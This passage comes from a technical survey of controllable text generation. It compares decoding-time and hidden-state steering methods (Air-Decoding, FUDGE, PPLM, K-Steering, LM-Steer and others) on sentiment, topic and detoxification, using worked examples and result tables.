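Air-Decoding's text is somewhat less varied. On sentiment, its Distinct-2 score was 0.55, compared with 0.65 for DExperts. The score fell steadily from 0.61 to 0.55 as the control strength rose from 10 to 140.

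Zhong and colleagues did not test FUDGE, but *Plug-in Language Model* (Yang, Ma and Cheng, 2024) tested it on GPT-2 medium. FUDGE produced the intended sentiment in 91% of texts meant to be positive and 95% of those meant to be negative, but its average perplexity was 264, compared with 11 for the unedited model. An automatic grammar score fell from 0.75 to 0.25. Human raters, however, found FUDGE almost as fluent as PPLM, scoring them 3.24 and 3.33 out of 5, although PPLM's perplexity was only 15. FUDGE's perplexity varied enormously between texts, so a minority with very high perplexity may have raised the average.

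### The comparison on toxicity

For detoxification, Zhong and colleagues used 203 prompts that often lead to toxic text but scored no higher than 0.5 for toxicity themselves. Each method generated 20 continuations per prompt, and the table gives their average toxicity score, multiplied by 100. DisCup, which trains a prompt with the help of a classifier, used GPT-2 large, so the fairer comparison is with the large version of Air-Decoding.

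| Method | Average toxicity | Perplexity | Attribute rating | Fluency rating | Prompt fit rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPLM | 30.0 | 148.50 | – | – | – |
| GeDi | 20.5 | 166.01 | – | – | – |
| DExperts | 20.0 | 58.06 | 3.53 | 3.36 | 3.45 |
| Air-Decoding, medium | 18.5 | 48.29 | 3.85 | 3.56 | 3.74 |
| DisCup, large | 14.8 | 63.90 | 3.90 | 3.04 | 3.36 |
| Air-Decoding, large | 21.6 | 38.86 | 3.76 | 3.64 | 3.68 |

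Here Air-Decoding has a clear advantage in fluency but not in toxicity. It leads DExperts by 1.5 points on toxicity, and DisCup's text is less toxic than its own. Zhong and colleagues copied the results for PPLM and GeDi from an earlier paper, so changes to Perspective API could account for part of the differences between Air-Decoding and those two methods.

### Whether reconstruction is only weaker steering

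Reconstruction brings the attribute weights closer together, and lowering the control strength does the same to their powers. For "good" and "of", reconstruction at any strength has the same effect as using the original weights at that strength divided by 2.4. By that ratio, Air-Decoding's setting of 140 for sentiment would correspond to about 58 with the original weights, and its success might only show that the other methods' control strength was set too high.

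Zhong and colleagues ran Air-Decoding with and without reconstruction over a range of control strengths. On sentiment, both versions became highly accurate at high strengths, but perplexity kept rising only without reconstruction. This favours reconstruction but isn't conclusive. Accuracy can't rise much once it is near 100%, so the version without reconstruction may have reached the same accuracy at a lower strength, before its text deteriorated. A decisive test would compare perplexity at the lowest strength at which each version reaches a set accuracy, such as 95%. The published analysis instead compares the two versions at each strength.

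The version without reconstruction had lower toxicity scores, but its fluency declined. At least part of reconstruction's effect on this task looks like weaker steering.

Reconstruction can also reverse the order of two words' attribute weights. Suppose "superb" has a probability of 0.00002 in the positive model and 0.000001 in the negative one, because it hardly ever follows "The painting". Its original weight is 0.95, higher than the 0.909 of "good", but after reconstruction it is 0.56, well below the 0.667 of "good". The order reverses because, with −1/ln(p), the weight depends on how probable the word is in each model as well as on the ratio between the two probabilities. A word that is unlikely in both models at this point gets a weight close to 0.5, however positive it is. Changing the control strength can never reverse the order, because raising both weights to the same positive power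 preserves it.

This fits with the overlap between the 200 highest-ranked tokens in the base model, the attribute distribution and the steered output. With reconstruction, about 10% of the steered model's top tokens were on all three lists at high control strengths, compared with only 1% without it. The same explanation would also account for why the method needs well-trained prefixes. With fewer than 500 training examples per prefix, perplexity rose with the control strength despite reconstruction.

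The example with "good" and "of" still doesn't explain why text remains fluent at a strength of 140, because even the reconstructed ratio of 1.45, raised to that power, exceeds 10^22. One likely reason is that the attribute weights also depend on what the model has already written. Once the text favours the positive class by 100 to 1, "good" and "of" have reconstructed weights of 0.995 and 0.988, so at strength 140 "good" gains only a factor of 2.5 over "of". The original weights also converge, but by then a misplaced word may already be in the text. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that they did not investigate the fundamental reason why reconstruction works.

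### Adjustable strength and larger models

Another way to avoid collapse is to steer strongly only where needed. *RSA-Control* (Wang and Demberg, 2024) uses the same weighting rule as GeDi but computes a new strength for each token. It first tries a minimum strength, such as 10, and compares the five most probable tokens with and without steering. Suppose the five with steering have half the base probability and 1.25 times the attribute probability of the five without it. The method then adds 0.5/1.25, or 40%, of a maximum extra strength. If that maximum is also 10, the strength for this token is 14. The extra strength is therefore small where the minimum already steers well or greatly lowers the base probability.

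The class-conditional models are copies of the smallest GPT-2 with different prompts, so they need no training. On 1,199 strongly toxic prompts, the method reduced the share of GPT-2 large's continuations that were toxic from 52% to 26%, while perplexity rose from 27 to 39. GeDi reduced the share to 8% with a perplexity of 51, and DExperts to 10% with a perplexity of 41. GeDi's perplexity here was less than twice the unedited model's, which supports the suspicion that its perplexity of 170 on sentiment was due in large part to the settings.

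Adjusting the strength gave a better balance between toxicity and perplexity than any fixed strength from 10 to 20, except on GPT-2 XL, the largest model in that test. The advantage may therefore not carry over to larger models.

Wang and Demberg also used the method with Llama 2 7B Chat, Meta's instruction-following model, to summarise news articles for primary-school pupils. A prompt alone raised the score on a standard readability scale from 54 to 76. Adding steering raised it to 79 at strengths from 5 to 15 and to 80 at strengths from 10 to 20. Overlap with human-written summaries fell from 28.6 with the prompt alone to 25.7 and 25.0, respectively. Raters found the steered summaries as faithful to the articles as the prompted ones. The summaries did not collapse at these strengths, but steering added little to the effect of the prompt.

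The 2025 evidence on larger models mostly concerns control. *Palette of Language Models* (2025) tested Llama 2 7B and found that sentiment scores tended to rise with attribute strength, but this result doesn't show what happened to fluency. *TRACE Back from the Future* (2025) predicts the finished text, as FUDGE does, but replaces FUDGE's classifier of partial texts with a simpler probabilistic model that estimates the chance of a suitable ending. It reports that this method achieves state-of-the-art detoxification with almost no loss of speed and scales well to modern models.

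Better estimates of the attribute probability should reduce the need for a high strength, but they don't change how the exponent reweights words. A larger base model may give misplaced words lower probabilities, which would allow a higher strength, but a large enough exponent will still outweigh those low probabilities.

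## Changing stored hidden states by gradient

GeDi and FUDGE reweight the word probabilities after the base model has computed them. PPLM uses the attribute score earlier, to change the keys and values that the model has stored for the text so far. The score depends on these keys and values, so PPLM can use the score's gradient to calculate which changes would raise it. The model then computes new word probabilities from the altered keys and values.

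### One token, step by step

Suppose GPT-2 medium, the base model in the PPLM experiments, has to continue "The potato", and the attribute is science. The program runs the model forward to get next-word probabilities. An attribute model then scores the result as log p(a | x), where p(a | x) is the estimated probability that text x has attribute a.

The program then runs a backward pass, working from the score back through the layers to compute the gradient, which has one entry for every number in the stored keys and values. Each entry is the rate at which the score would change if that number increased slightly.

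Dathathri and colleagues write H for the stored keys and values and ΔH for the edit, which starts at zero. Each update is

ΔH ← ΔH + α × g / ‖g‖^γ

g is the gradient of log p(a | H + ΔH), ‖g‖ is its length (computed separately for each layer), and the step size α sets the control strength. With γ = 1, dividing by ‖g‖ keeps only the gradient's direction, so every update moves a layer's keys and values by a distance of exactly α.

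The gradient changes as the edit grows, so the program makes 3 to 10 small updates, each with its own forward and backward pass, instead of one large one. A final forward pass with H + ΔH gives the edited probabilities. The program mixes them with the base model's probabilities, draws a token and repeats the procedure for the next token.

When steering text toward a topic, Dathathri and colleagues edited only the keys and values of the five most recent tokens, which they found made the text more fluent. These edits remain stored, so the program may change the same token's keys and values at up to five successive steps.

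### A bag of words as the attribute model

The simplest attribute model is a list of topic words, called a bag of words. The science list has about 50 words, including "data", "laws" and "experiment". The score is ln m, where m is the total probability the language model gives to the listed words at the next position.

The effect of each logit on this score follows from softmax. Raising the logit of word i by a tiny amount ε raises its probability p_i by ε × p_i(1 − p_i) and lowers every other probability p_j by ε × p_i × p_j. Summed over the bag, m rises by ε × p_i(1 − m) if word i is in the bag and falls by ε × p_i × m if it isn't. Dividing by m turns a small change in m into a change in ln m, so the gradient on the logit of word i is

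p_i × (1/m − 1) if word i is in the bag

−p_i if it is not

If the listed words have a total probability m of 0.5 and "data" accounts for half of that, the gradient on "data" is 0.25 × (2 − 1), or 0.25. If m is only 0.01 and "data" again accounts for half, the gradient is 0.005 × (100 − 1), or about 0.5. The gradients over the whole bag add up to 1 − m, so they are largest when the listed words are least probable. This is because the score is a logarithm, so raising m from 0.00001 to 0.0001 increases it as much as raising m from 0.01 to 0.1.

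A text about science needs a science word only now and then, not at every position. Dathathri and colleagues wanted at least one listed word per passage, so for topics they divided the gradient by the largest gradient length so far instead of the current one. A position with a smaller gradient than an earlier one then gets a smaller update. They write that updates therefore shrink where listed words are unlikely. But the gradient with respect to the logits is largest there, so any shrinking would have to arise further back, between the logits and the stored keys and values. They published no measurements of this shrinking.

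Each word in the bag contributes to the total gradient in proportion p_i/m, so most of the increase goes to the listed words that are already most probable. This helps grammar, but the most probable word may have the wrong meaning for the topic. In one sample, with the topic outer space and the prompt "The pizza", the text describes a restaurant with "space to accommodate two additional space spaces". Dathathri and colleagues had to double or triple the step size for such unlikely pairings of topic and prompt.

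In one science sample, the related words "question" and "philosophers" appear before the first listed word, "laws", even though words outside the bag have negative gradients, which should make them rarer. The program edits keys and values, which affect the logits of many related words together.

### A classifier and the expected next word

Sentiment is harder to capture with a word list, so Dathathri and colleagues trained a classifier on film reviews. Its single layer takes the average of the final hidden states over the text as input and has only 1,025 weights per class.

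The classifier should judge the text with the next word included, but the program hasn't drawn that word yet. Drawing it first would leave no usable gradient. A tiny change to a stored key would usually lead to the same word, leaving the score unchanged, and occasionally to a different word, making the score jump.

PPLM therefore uses the expected next embedding, which is the average of all the words' input vectors, weighted by their edited probabilities. If "good" had a probability of 0.6 and "bad" 0.4, this would be 0.6 times the vector for "good" plus 0.4 times the vector for "bad". The model processes this blend as if it were a word, and the classifier includes the resulting hidden state in its average. A small change in the keys and values then changes the probabilities, the blend and the score smoothly, so the program can compute the gradient of the score with respect to the keys and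 values.

The estimate is biased because the model's response to a blend of two words is not the average of its responses to each. Dathathri and colleagues accepted the bias because they expected the standard alternatives to converge more slowly.

### The KL term and the geometric mean

Optimising only for the attribute score ruins the text. Uber's *Controlling Text Generation with Plug and Play Language Models* (2019), a blog post by some of the same researchers, gives "great great great great great" as an example of what can result when the attribute is positivity. PPLM has two safeguards against this.

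The program applies a KL penalty by subtracting 0.01 times the KL divergence between the edited and base distributions from the attribute score, then follows the gradient of the result. The published code computes KL(q ‖ p), where q is the edited distribution and p is the base one, so the penalty is large when the edited model often picks words to which the base model assigns very low probability.

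With a coefficient of 0.01, the KL penalty is small compared with the attribute score. If an edit raises the total probability of the listed words from 0.001 to 0.9, the score rises by ln 900, or 6.8. If the edit scales all the listed words by one factor and all the others by another, the divergence is 5.9 nats, and the penalty is only 0.06. Even if the divergence were ten times as large, the penalty would be less than a tenth of the gain in score. The step size and the number of updates therefore probably limit the edit much more than the penalty does.

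The other safeguard acts after the updates. Instead of sampling from q, the program samples from a normalised geometric mean of q and p:

s(w) = q(w)^c × p(w)^(1−c) / Z

Dividing by Z, the sum of the numerators over the vocabulary, makes the probabilities add up to 1. The result equals the edited distribution when the exponent c is 1 and the base model's distribution when c is 0. Dathathri and colleagues recommend a c of 0.8 to 0.95.

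The geometric mean is the best compromise between the two distributions in a precise sense. Consider any distribution r over the next word and add up its divergences from q and p, with weights c and 1 − c:

c × KL(r ‖ q) + (1 − c) × KL(r ‖ p)

= sum over w of r(w) × [ ln r(w) − c ln q(w) − (1 − c) ln p(w) ]

= KL(r ‖ s) − ln Z

The last step uses the definition of s, which gives c ln q(w) + (1 − c) ln p(w) = ln s(w) + ln Z. Since Z doesn't depend on r, and KL(r ‖ s) is zero when r = s and positive otherwise, the weighted sum is smallest when r is the geometric mean s.

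Suppose the edited model gives "experiment" a probability of 0.5 and "is" 0.2, while the base model gives them 0.0001 and 0.4. With c = 0.9, the two words become about equally likely, so the 10% weight on the base model cancels the edited model's 2.5 to 1 preference for "experiment". But taking the geometric mean is equivalent to multiplying the edit's change to every logit by c. A slightly weaker edit to the logits would have the same effect, and a strong enough edit can still make a word likely when the base model gives it a low probability.

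Dathathri and colleagues published no test of the KL term alone. They used the same coefficient throughout and measured edited text only with both safeguards in place. The example from Uber suggests that some pull towards the base model is necessary, but it includes no measurements and doesn't separate the effect of the KL penalty from that of the geometric mean.

Their samples at different strengths show that the safeguards can fail. They raised the step size for the prompt "The potato" and the science topic, keeping everything else the same, including the KL coefficient. At 0.04, the text is grammatical but absurd, and describes potatoes as having a structure called an electron spin resonance. At 0.05, it breaks down into "experiment experiment experiment" after a sentence and a half, and at 0.1 it does so almost at once. Zhong and colleagues later called this pattern attribute collapse.

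Two other samples broke down at a step size of 0.03, which had worked elsewhere, but stayed readable when the program stopped editing after the first 20 tokens. In the instructions for their *PPLM* code, Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019) recommend reducing repetition by stopping the edits early, using a smaller step size, raising the KL coefficient or lowering the exponent in the geometric mean.

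### Editing compared with choosing the best sample

The program can also use the attribute model to rank texts without editing hidden states. It can generate ten texts, discard the repetitive ones and keep those with the highest attribute scores. Dathathri and colleagues tested editing and ranking separately and together, on 420 texts per method for seven topics and 90 for positive and negative sentiment. People judged whether each text matched the attribute and rated its fluency from 1 to 5.

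| Method | Topic match (%) | Perplexity, topic | Fluency, topic | Sentiment match (%) | Perplexity, sentiment | Fluency, sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 11.1 | 39.9 | 3.60 | 19.3 | 42.1 | 3.54 |
| GPT-2, ranked | 15.8 | 38.4 | 3.68 | 41.5 | 44.6 | 3.65 |
| PPLM | 46.9 | 43.6 | 3.39 | 39.6 | 41.8 | 2.79 |
| PPLM, ranked | 51.7 | 44.0 | 3.52 | 73.7 | 46.6 | 3.29 |

For topic control, editing quadrupled the share of matching texts and lowered fluency by about 0.2 points. Ranking ten unedited continuations achieved little, presumably because often none of them was on the topic. With editing, matches rose from 5% to 57% for religion and from 20% to 72% for politics, but only from 4% to 19% for the military. At the same settings, the topics with the largest gains also lost the most fluency, which fell by 0.46 for religion and 0.29 for politics but rose slightly for the military.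 The published match rates for edited text on space and computers don't fit the overall average and are probably misprints.

On sentiment, ranking ordinary GPT-2 samples worked as well as editing overall and produced more fluent text (3.65 against 2.79). Editing helped more with positive texts, which GPT-2 rarely wrote by itself. It raised their share from 4% to 42%, while ranking raised it to 28%. For negative texts, editing raised the share only from 35% to 38%, while ranking raised it to 55%.

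Combining editing with ranking worked much better than either method alone, but the edited texts were still less fluent. Ranking raised the fluency of edited sentiment texts from 2.79 to 3.29, partly because it discards repetitive samples, but ranked texts without editing scored 3.65. Perplexity barely changed, from 42.1 before editing to 41.8 after, even though readers rated the edited texts three quarters of a point lower.

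Steering with an attribute model can fail entirely, as it did for a third attribute, clickbait. Editing alone reduced the share of clickbait texts from 36% to 33%, raised perplexity from 39 to 54 and lowered fluency from 3.46 to 2.85. Combining editing with ranking raised the share to 61%, compared with 49% for ranking alone.

Dathathri and colleagues conclude that changing the model's internal state works better than reweighting the output. For the topic comparison, they multiplied the probabilities of the listed words by 11, which is the same as adding 2.4 to their logits. With this reweighting, 36% of texts matched the topic, against 48% with PPLM. However, they kept the best of each batch of ten PPLM samples but took only one sample per attempt from the reweighted model, and they tried only one strength of reweighting. In Yang and Klein's later test, FUDGE, which reweights the output,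 beat PPLM at topic control.

PPLM also compared well with CTRL, a model with 1.6 billion weights trained to follow labels for about 50 kinds of text. Ranked PPLM matched the topic in 56% of cases and CTRL in 50%, with nearly the same fluency. PPLM used a model less than a quarter of CTRL's size and needed only a word list, with no further training.

### Detoxification

To make text less toxic, PPLM moves the keys and values in the direction that lowers a toxicity classifier's score. Dathathri and colleagues trained the classifier on labelled online comments and had four volunteers judge 50 texts per prompt with and without editing.

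Ten of the prompts were adversarial triggers, nonsense strings optimised by the method of Wallace and colleagues (2019) to make GPT-2 write racist text. Editing reduced the number of toxic continuations from 318 of 500 (63.6%) to 23 of 500 (4.6%). The reduction was highly significant for every trigger.

The three natural prompts were single words naming ethnic or religious groups. The toxic share fell from 10% to 6% for "Asians" and from 12% to 4% for "Jews", but rose from 8% to 10% for "Blacks". None of these changes was significant (p = 0.23, 0.07 and 0.36). With 50 texts per prompt, each percentage represents two to six toxic texts, so the test could have missed a real decrease or increase in toxicity.

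The large effect on triggers may be weak evidence about ordinary prompts. The search had fitted each string to the unedited GPT-2, so almost any change to the stored keys and values might have weakened it. They didn't report a control edit of the same size in a random direction, which would have been useful. They also didn't test triggers optimised against the edited model, or have anyone rate the fluency of the detoxified text. The weak result on natural prompts agrees with the later test by Liu and colleagues, in which PPLM made almost no difference.

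### A gradient without the language model

PPLM's main practical drawback is that it is slow. Every update needs a forward and a backward pass through the whole language model, and the classifier version must also process the blended word each time. With ten updates, one token takes more than 20 passes. Dathathri and colleagues gave no timings, but in the later comparisons PPLM took roughly 50 to 70 times as long as plain GPT-2.

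K-Steering, which Oozeer, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Steering*, introduced, avoids the backward passes through the language model. It trains a small classifier with two hidden layers to recognise attributes directly from the hidden state h at one layer. During generation, it changes the hidden state by

h ← h − α × gradient of L(h)

The loss L is the classifier's average score for unwanted attributes minus its average score for wanted ones. The program computes the gradient of L by backpropagating through only the small classifier. The language model then continues from the new hidden state as usual.

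If the classifier's score were a linear function of h, say u·h + b, the gradient would be u for every text, and the method would add the same vector each time, as in ordinary steering with a fixed vector. With a non-linear classifier, the direction depends on the current hidden state. Oozeer and colleagues expected this to help when steering towards several attributes at once, because averaging fixed vectors dilutes each of them.

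Oozeer and colleagues set K-Steering's strength, α, in advance with a binary search instead of using a KL penalty. GPT-4o mini rated the coherence of sample texts from 0 to 100, and the search raised α after an acceptable rating and lowered it after a poor one. After 12 rounds, they kept the largest acceptable value. They calibrated the competing methods in the same way, so the comparison uses the strongest setting with an acceptable rating for each method.

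K-Steering was tested with combinations of one to three tones or debating styles on three instruction-following models with 3 to 7 billion weights. The main measure was a second classifier of the same design, trained on separate examples, which read the attributes from the model's last layer rather than from the text. By this measure, K-Steering beat a fixed-vector method in every case and tied once with another method that uses learned vectors. A language model that judged the texts themselves agreed with the classifier on the better method in only 10 of 15 cases. The classifier had found the largest differences in these 15 cases, so the advantage in the actual text is much less certain.

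Most of these tests used a single gradient step. Several small steps improved the steering, but several large steps damaged the text, as in PPLM.

### Gradients on sparse features

In *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features*, Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas (2026) edit the attention queries, which determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next hidden state. They argue that editing the queries does less damage because it changes how the model combines existing information instead of adding a vector to the hidden state.

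A single number in a query may help represent several unrelated features of the text. One method separates these features by training a sparse autoencoder for each attention head. This small network converts the query into a longer list of numbers z, most of them zero, from which it can reconstruct the query. For each attribute k, the method averages the lists from example texts to get a prototype c_k. The probability of an attribute is a softmax over the negative squared distances from z to the prototypes.

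The program first generates a text without steering, encodes its queries and then changes z step by step to raise the probability of the target attribute. Differentiating the logarithm of that probability gives a simple direction:

2 × (c_target − sum over k of P(k | z) × c_k)

The update moves z in the direction from the current mixture of prototypes to the target prototype. As the target's probability approaches 1, the mixture approaches the target prototype and the gradient approaches zero, so the edit stops by itself once z is clearly closest to the target.

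In one test, models had to find short, safe or long paths through small mazes described in text. A path counted only if it was valid and matched or beat a reference solution. The models had already had further training on the task. On Qwen3 4B, the method succeeded on 55.5% of short paths, 15.2% of safe ones and 8.4% of long ones. Adding a fixed vector to the hidden state instead succeeded on 53.9%, 4.2% and 5.6%.

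Most of that gain seems to come from editing the sparse features rather than from using the gradient. A fixed direction in the same features reached 54.8%, 14.2% and 8.2%, within one percentage point of the gradient method on each target. The gradient method also wasn't always less disruptive. On Phi-3 mini, more than half of its paths broke the rules of the maze, compared with fewer than 40% for the fixed vector in the hidden state.

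Another test steered feedback on programming exercises towards one of six levels of thinking, from remembering facts to creating something new. GPT-4o recognised the intended level in 25% of the texts, compared with 22% for the fixed vector in the hidden state and 17% expected by chance. Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas also tried penalising the squared distance between z and its original value, which serves a similar purpose to a KL penalty. With this penalty, the model mostly produced feedback at its default level, evaluation. It succeeded in 80% of cases when evaluation was the target, but in at most 16% for each of the other five levels. Such a penalty can therefore prevent steering, at least at the strength they used.

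For truthfulness, they applied the gradient directly to the queries, without the sparse features. They scored truthfulness by multiplying the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones. They also measured the change in next-word probabilities by the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is the average KL divergence of the edited and base distributions from their midpoint.

| Method | Score, Qwen (%) | Mean divergence, Qwen | Score, Llama (%) | Mean divergence, Llama |
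|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 67.5 | – | 73.7 | – |
| Fixed vectors in attention heads | 67.8 | 0.010 | 74.2 | 0.033 |
| Fixed vector in the hidden state | 69.1 | 0.107 | 75.7 | 0.064 |
| Fixed vector in the queries | 70.8 | 0.031 | 78.7 | 0.082 |
| Gradient on the queries | 74.1 | 0.002 | 79.3 | 0.001 |

The gradient method had the highest scores and by far the smallest divergence, although its objective doesn't penalise divergence. The automatic stop may explain much of this. With only two prototypes, such as true and false answers, the formula reduces to 2 × P(other | z) × (c_target − c_other). The direction is then the same for every text, so the method is equivalent to adding a fixed steering vector whose strength varies with the text. The strength is high where the model is far from the target and close to zero where it is already there. The results for Qwen fit this explanation.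 The gradient method's median divergence was less than a third of its mean, so most texts changed very little and a few changed much more, whereas the fixed vector in the hidden state had a median close to its mean.

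## Editing inner layers and reading the edit as word scores

A steering vector is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that people can't interpret directly. The output matrix, which turns the final hidden state into word scores, can do the same for any vector of the same length. Researchers use it to see which words score highest at an inner layer and which words' scores an edit is likely to raise.

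### Inner-layer logits

In the earlier example with "The painting", the final hidden state was 2 and 1, which gave "of" a logit of 3.0 and "good" a logit of 1.1. Suppose the state after a middle layer was 0 and 2. Applying the output matrix to this state gives "of" a score of 1.2 × 0 + 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 and "good" a score of 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. These scores are inner-layer logits, and at this layer "good" scores higher than "of".

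The remaining layers then add 2 and −1 to the state. The output matrix gives this addition scores of 1.8 for "of" and −0.7 for "good". Adding these scores to the inner-layer logits gives the final logits, 3.0 and 1.1. In general, the final logits are the inner-layer logits plus the word scores of everything that later layers add.

Those later additions often change the ranking. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, checked at which layer the most probable next word stops changing in a 24-layer GPT-2. It stopped changing only at the last layer in 34% of cases, and within the last three layers in 58%. In only 12% of cases, it stopped changing in the first half of the model.

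The reading is approximate for two more reasons. GPT-2 normalises the final hidden state, rescaling its numbers to a standard size before applying the output matrix, so the simple sum above is not exact. Training also doesn't directly push inner layers to make sense as word scores. In *GloSS over Toxicity*, Duan, Yin and colleagues (2025) averaged the activations of GPT-2 medium over 1,000 Wikipedia sentences. The highest-scoring tokens at the last layer were ordinary ones such as "the", "and" and "in", but those at the first layer included "Citiz", "mum" and "Levy", which are unlikely to be the model's best guesses for the next word.

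### Value vectors

The feed-forward layer is the small network that follows attention in each layer. It compares the hidden state h with a fixed set of key vectors. Each comparison yields a coefficient m, which multiplies a matching value vector v, and the layer adds up the results:

output = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + m₃v₃ + …

These keys and values are weights that the model learned in training, unlike the keys and values that attention computes for each token. The smallest GPT-2 has 3,072 value vectors in each of its 12 layers.

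The output matrix gives every value vector its own list of word scores. If a vector has a score of 0.5 for "coffee" and a coefficient of 3, it adds 1.5 to the inner-layer logit of "coffee". If the coefficient is negative, the vector lowers the logits of the words it would normally raise.

Geva and colleagues tested whether these lists are meaningful by having graduate students look for patterns in the 30 highest-scoring words of each of 120 value vectors from the smallest GPT-2. One vector's top words included "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda" and "burgers". The students could assign 37% of the words to a concept, compared with 16% for random vectors. Many value vectors therefore have a recognisable theme, but most of the top words don't fit one.

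Normalisation changes these lists only moderately. When Geva and colleagues normalised the value vectors before reading them, the top 30 words overlapped with the original lists by 64.5% on average. Random vectors had almost no overlap.

### Strengthening ten value vectors

Geva and colleagues also found that feed-forward layers work mainly by raising words' scores. When a word lost first place, the ten strongest value vectors in that layer had given it an average score of about 0.1, so other words had overtaken it without these vectors pushing it down. This suggested that raising harmless words might reduce toxicity without directly suppressing toxic ones.

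They searched the word lists for terms such as "safe" and "peace" and picked ten value vectors, which took less than five minutes. One gives high scores to "thanks" and "congratulations", another to "respectful", "honorable" and "decent". They then fixed the coefficients of these vectors at 3 for every text. GPT-2 continued 1,225 prompts that tend to lead to extremely toxic text, and Perspective API scored the 20-token continuations.

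| Method | Toxic (%) | Profane (%) | Threatening (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, unedited | 58.5 | 52.5 | 16.4 | 21.7 |
| Ten hand-picked vectors | 30.8 | 27.9 | 6.0 | 25.3 |
| Ten vectors with low toxicity scores | 52.7 | 47.6 | 13.3 | 23.8 |
| Self-debiasing | 37.2 | 32.0 | 7.8 | 23.9 |
| Word filter | 46.9 | 32.3 | 16.3 | – |

The hand-picked vectors nearly halved the share of toxic texts and cut threats by more than half. The word filter left threats unchanged, which fits the earlier evidence that threats often contain no banned word. Self-debiasing, which lowers the probability of words that become more likely when the model receives an instruction to be toxic, was less effective but raised perplexity less.

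Ten vectors picked at random from those with harmless word lists reduced toxicity by only a tenth, so the benefit of the chosen vectors seems to come from words about safety and courtesy in particular. The coefficients are the same at every token, so the edit makes "thanks" more likely even where the word doesn't fit. Geva and colleagues tested only one strength and didn't have people rate the text, so the moderate rise in perplexity is the only evidence of how much the edit harms its quality.

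### Edits at the last hidden state

At the last hidden state, after any normalisation, reading an edit as word scores is exact. Let W be the output matrix and Wh the list of logits that it computes from the state h. Adding a vector u gives

W(h + u) = Wh + Wu

The edit changes each word's logit by that word's entry in Wu, which is the dot product of u with the word's column in the output matrix. No later layer can alter the result.

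Suppose u = (−0.5, 1). The column for "of" is (1.2, 0.6), so its logit changes by −0.6 + 0.6 = 0. The column for "good" is (0.1, 0.9), so its logit rises by 0.85. If "great" has a similar column, (0.2, 1.0), its logit rises by 0.9. The changes for two words differ by at most the length of u times the distance between their columns. Words with similar columns therefore get similar logit changes, much as related words do when a program boosts words related to a keyword.

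In GPT-2 medium, the edit u has 1,024 numbers and the vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so no choice of u can set every logit independently. The product Wu shows which other words' logits the edit changes.

If u is the same at every step, so is Wu. Han, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Word Embeddings Are Steers for Language Models*, point out that such an edit is a fixed bias on each word. Like any fixed bias, it ignores whether a word fits the context.

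### LM-Steer

Han and colleagues avoid this by making the edit depend on the hidden state. Their method, LM-Steer, uses

u = ε × Mh

Here ε is the control strength and M is a learned square matrix. Suppose M copies the first number of h into the second place and puts zero in the first. At a strength of 0.5, the state (2, 1) gets the edit (0, 1), which raises the logit of "good" by 0.9. The state (−1, 1) gets (0, −0.5), which lowers it by 0.45. The same matrix can therefore raise a word's logit in one context and lower it in another.

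M is trained on the online comments that DExperts also used. Training keeps the language model's weights fixed and adjusts M so that the model predicts non-toxic comments well at strength +ε and toxic comments well at −ε. Both kinds of comment differ from ordinary web text, so a second matrix captures the differences they share. For GPT-2 large, M has about 1.6 million parameters, or 0.2% of the model's size.

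Han and colleagues tested LM-Steer on 10,000 non-toxic prompts with 25 continuations each. They also trained a fixed bias for every word, and comparing the two methods shows how much LM-Steer's dependence on context contributes.

| Method | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, unedited | 0.527 | 0.520 | 25.45 |
| DExperts, large extra models | 0.314 | 0.128 | 32.41 |
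| Fixed bias, GPT-2 large | 0.270 | 0.154 | 18.28 |
| LM-Steer, GPT-2 small | 0.296 | 0.129 | 36.87 |
| LM-Steer, GPT-2 medium | 0.215 | 0.059 | 43.56 |
| LM-Steer, GPT-2 large | 0.249 | 0.089 | 28.26 |

On GPT-2 large, LM-Steer has a toxicity probability of 0.089, compared with 0.520 for the unedited model, and its perplexity is only slightly higher. The comparison is imperfect because the figures for unedited GPT-2 and DExperts were probably copied from Liu and colleagues, who published identical ones three years earlier. Perspective API had changed in the meantime. Liu and colleagues also measured perplexity with GPT-2 XL, whereas Han and colleagues used GPT-2 large, which tends to assign low perplexity to its own text. This may be why the fixed bias appears to produce better text than no edit.

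The safest comparison is between LM-Steer and the fixed bias on the same model. LM-Steer had lower toxicity probability (0.089 against 0.154) but higher perplexity (28 against 18). Dependence on context evidently helps reduce toxicity, but a simple bias already achieves most of the reduction.

Raising the strength gradually made the text less fluent and less varied. On a separate set of prompts, toxicity probability fell from 0.56 at the default strength to 0.12 at eight times that strength, while perplexity rose from 24 to 31 and Distinct-2 fell from 0.85 to 0.80. Fluency didn't collapse within this range, but it presumably would at some higher strength, because the logits are Wh + ε × WMh and the second term dominates when ε is large enough.

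Human raters found little difference in toxicity. Four students compared 50 pairs of texts and judged LM-Steer's text less toxic than GPT-2's in 24.5% of cases and more toxic in 19%, with ties in the rest. Han and colleagues call LM-Steer significantly less toxic, but if these percentages come from 200 judgements, the split is 49 to 38, which could easily be chance. Fluency preferences were nearly even, at 21% against 21.5%.

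As with Wu, we can read off the words that M affects most. Han and colleagues split the matrix into its main directions and listed the words each direction favours. The first few lists are mostly insults such as "idiot" and "stupid". A later one mixes "destructive" and "partisan" with "disabled", "Republicans" and "Jeb". Steering away from toxicity may therefore also steer the model away from American politics.

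### Steering vectors in earlier layers

Adding a vector αv to the hidden state at an inner layer has a direct and an indirect effect. The added vector stays in the running total up to the last layer, where it contributes word scores of α × Wv, apart from normalisation. But the edit also changes the input to every layer in between, and Wv doesn't include the resulting changes in those layers' outputs. A vector can therefore have a strong effect on the text even if its word scores look meaningless.

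Normalisation may be one reason strong edits cause repetition. GPT-2 and similar models normalise the hidden state before each attention and feed-forward layer. If αv is much longer than h, normalising h + αv gives almost the same result as normalising v alone, whatever the text. The model then predicts from nearly the same state at every position, so it tends to repeat the same words.

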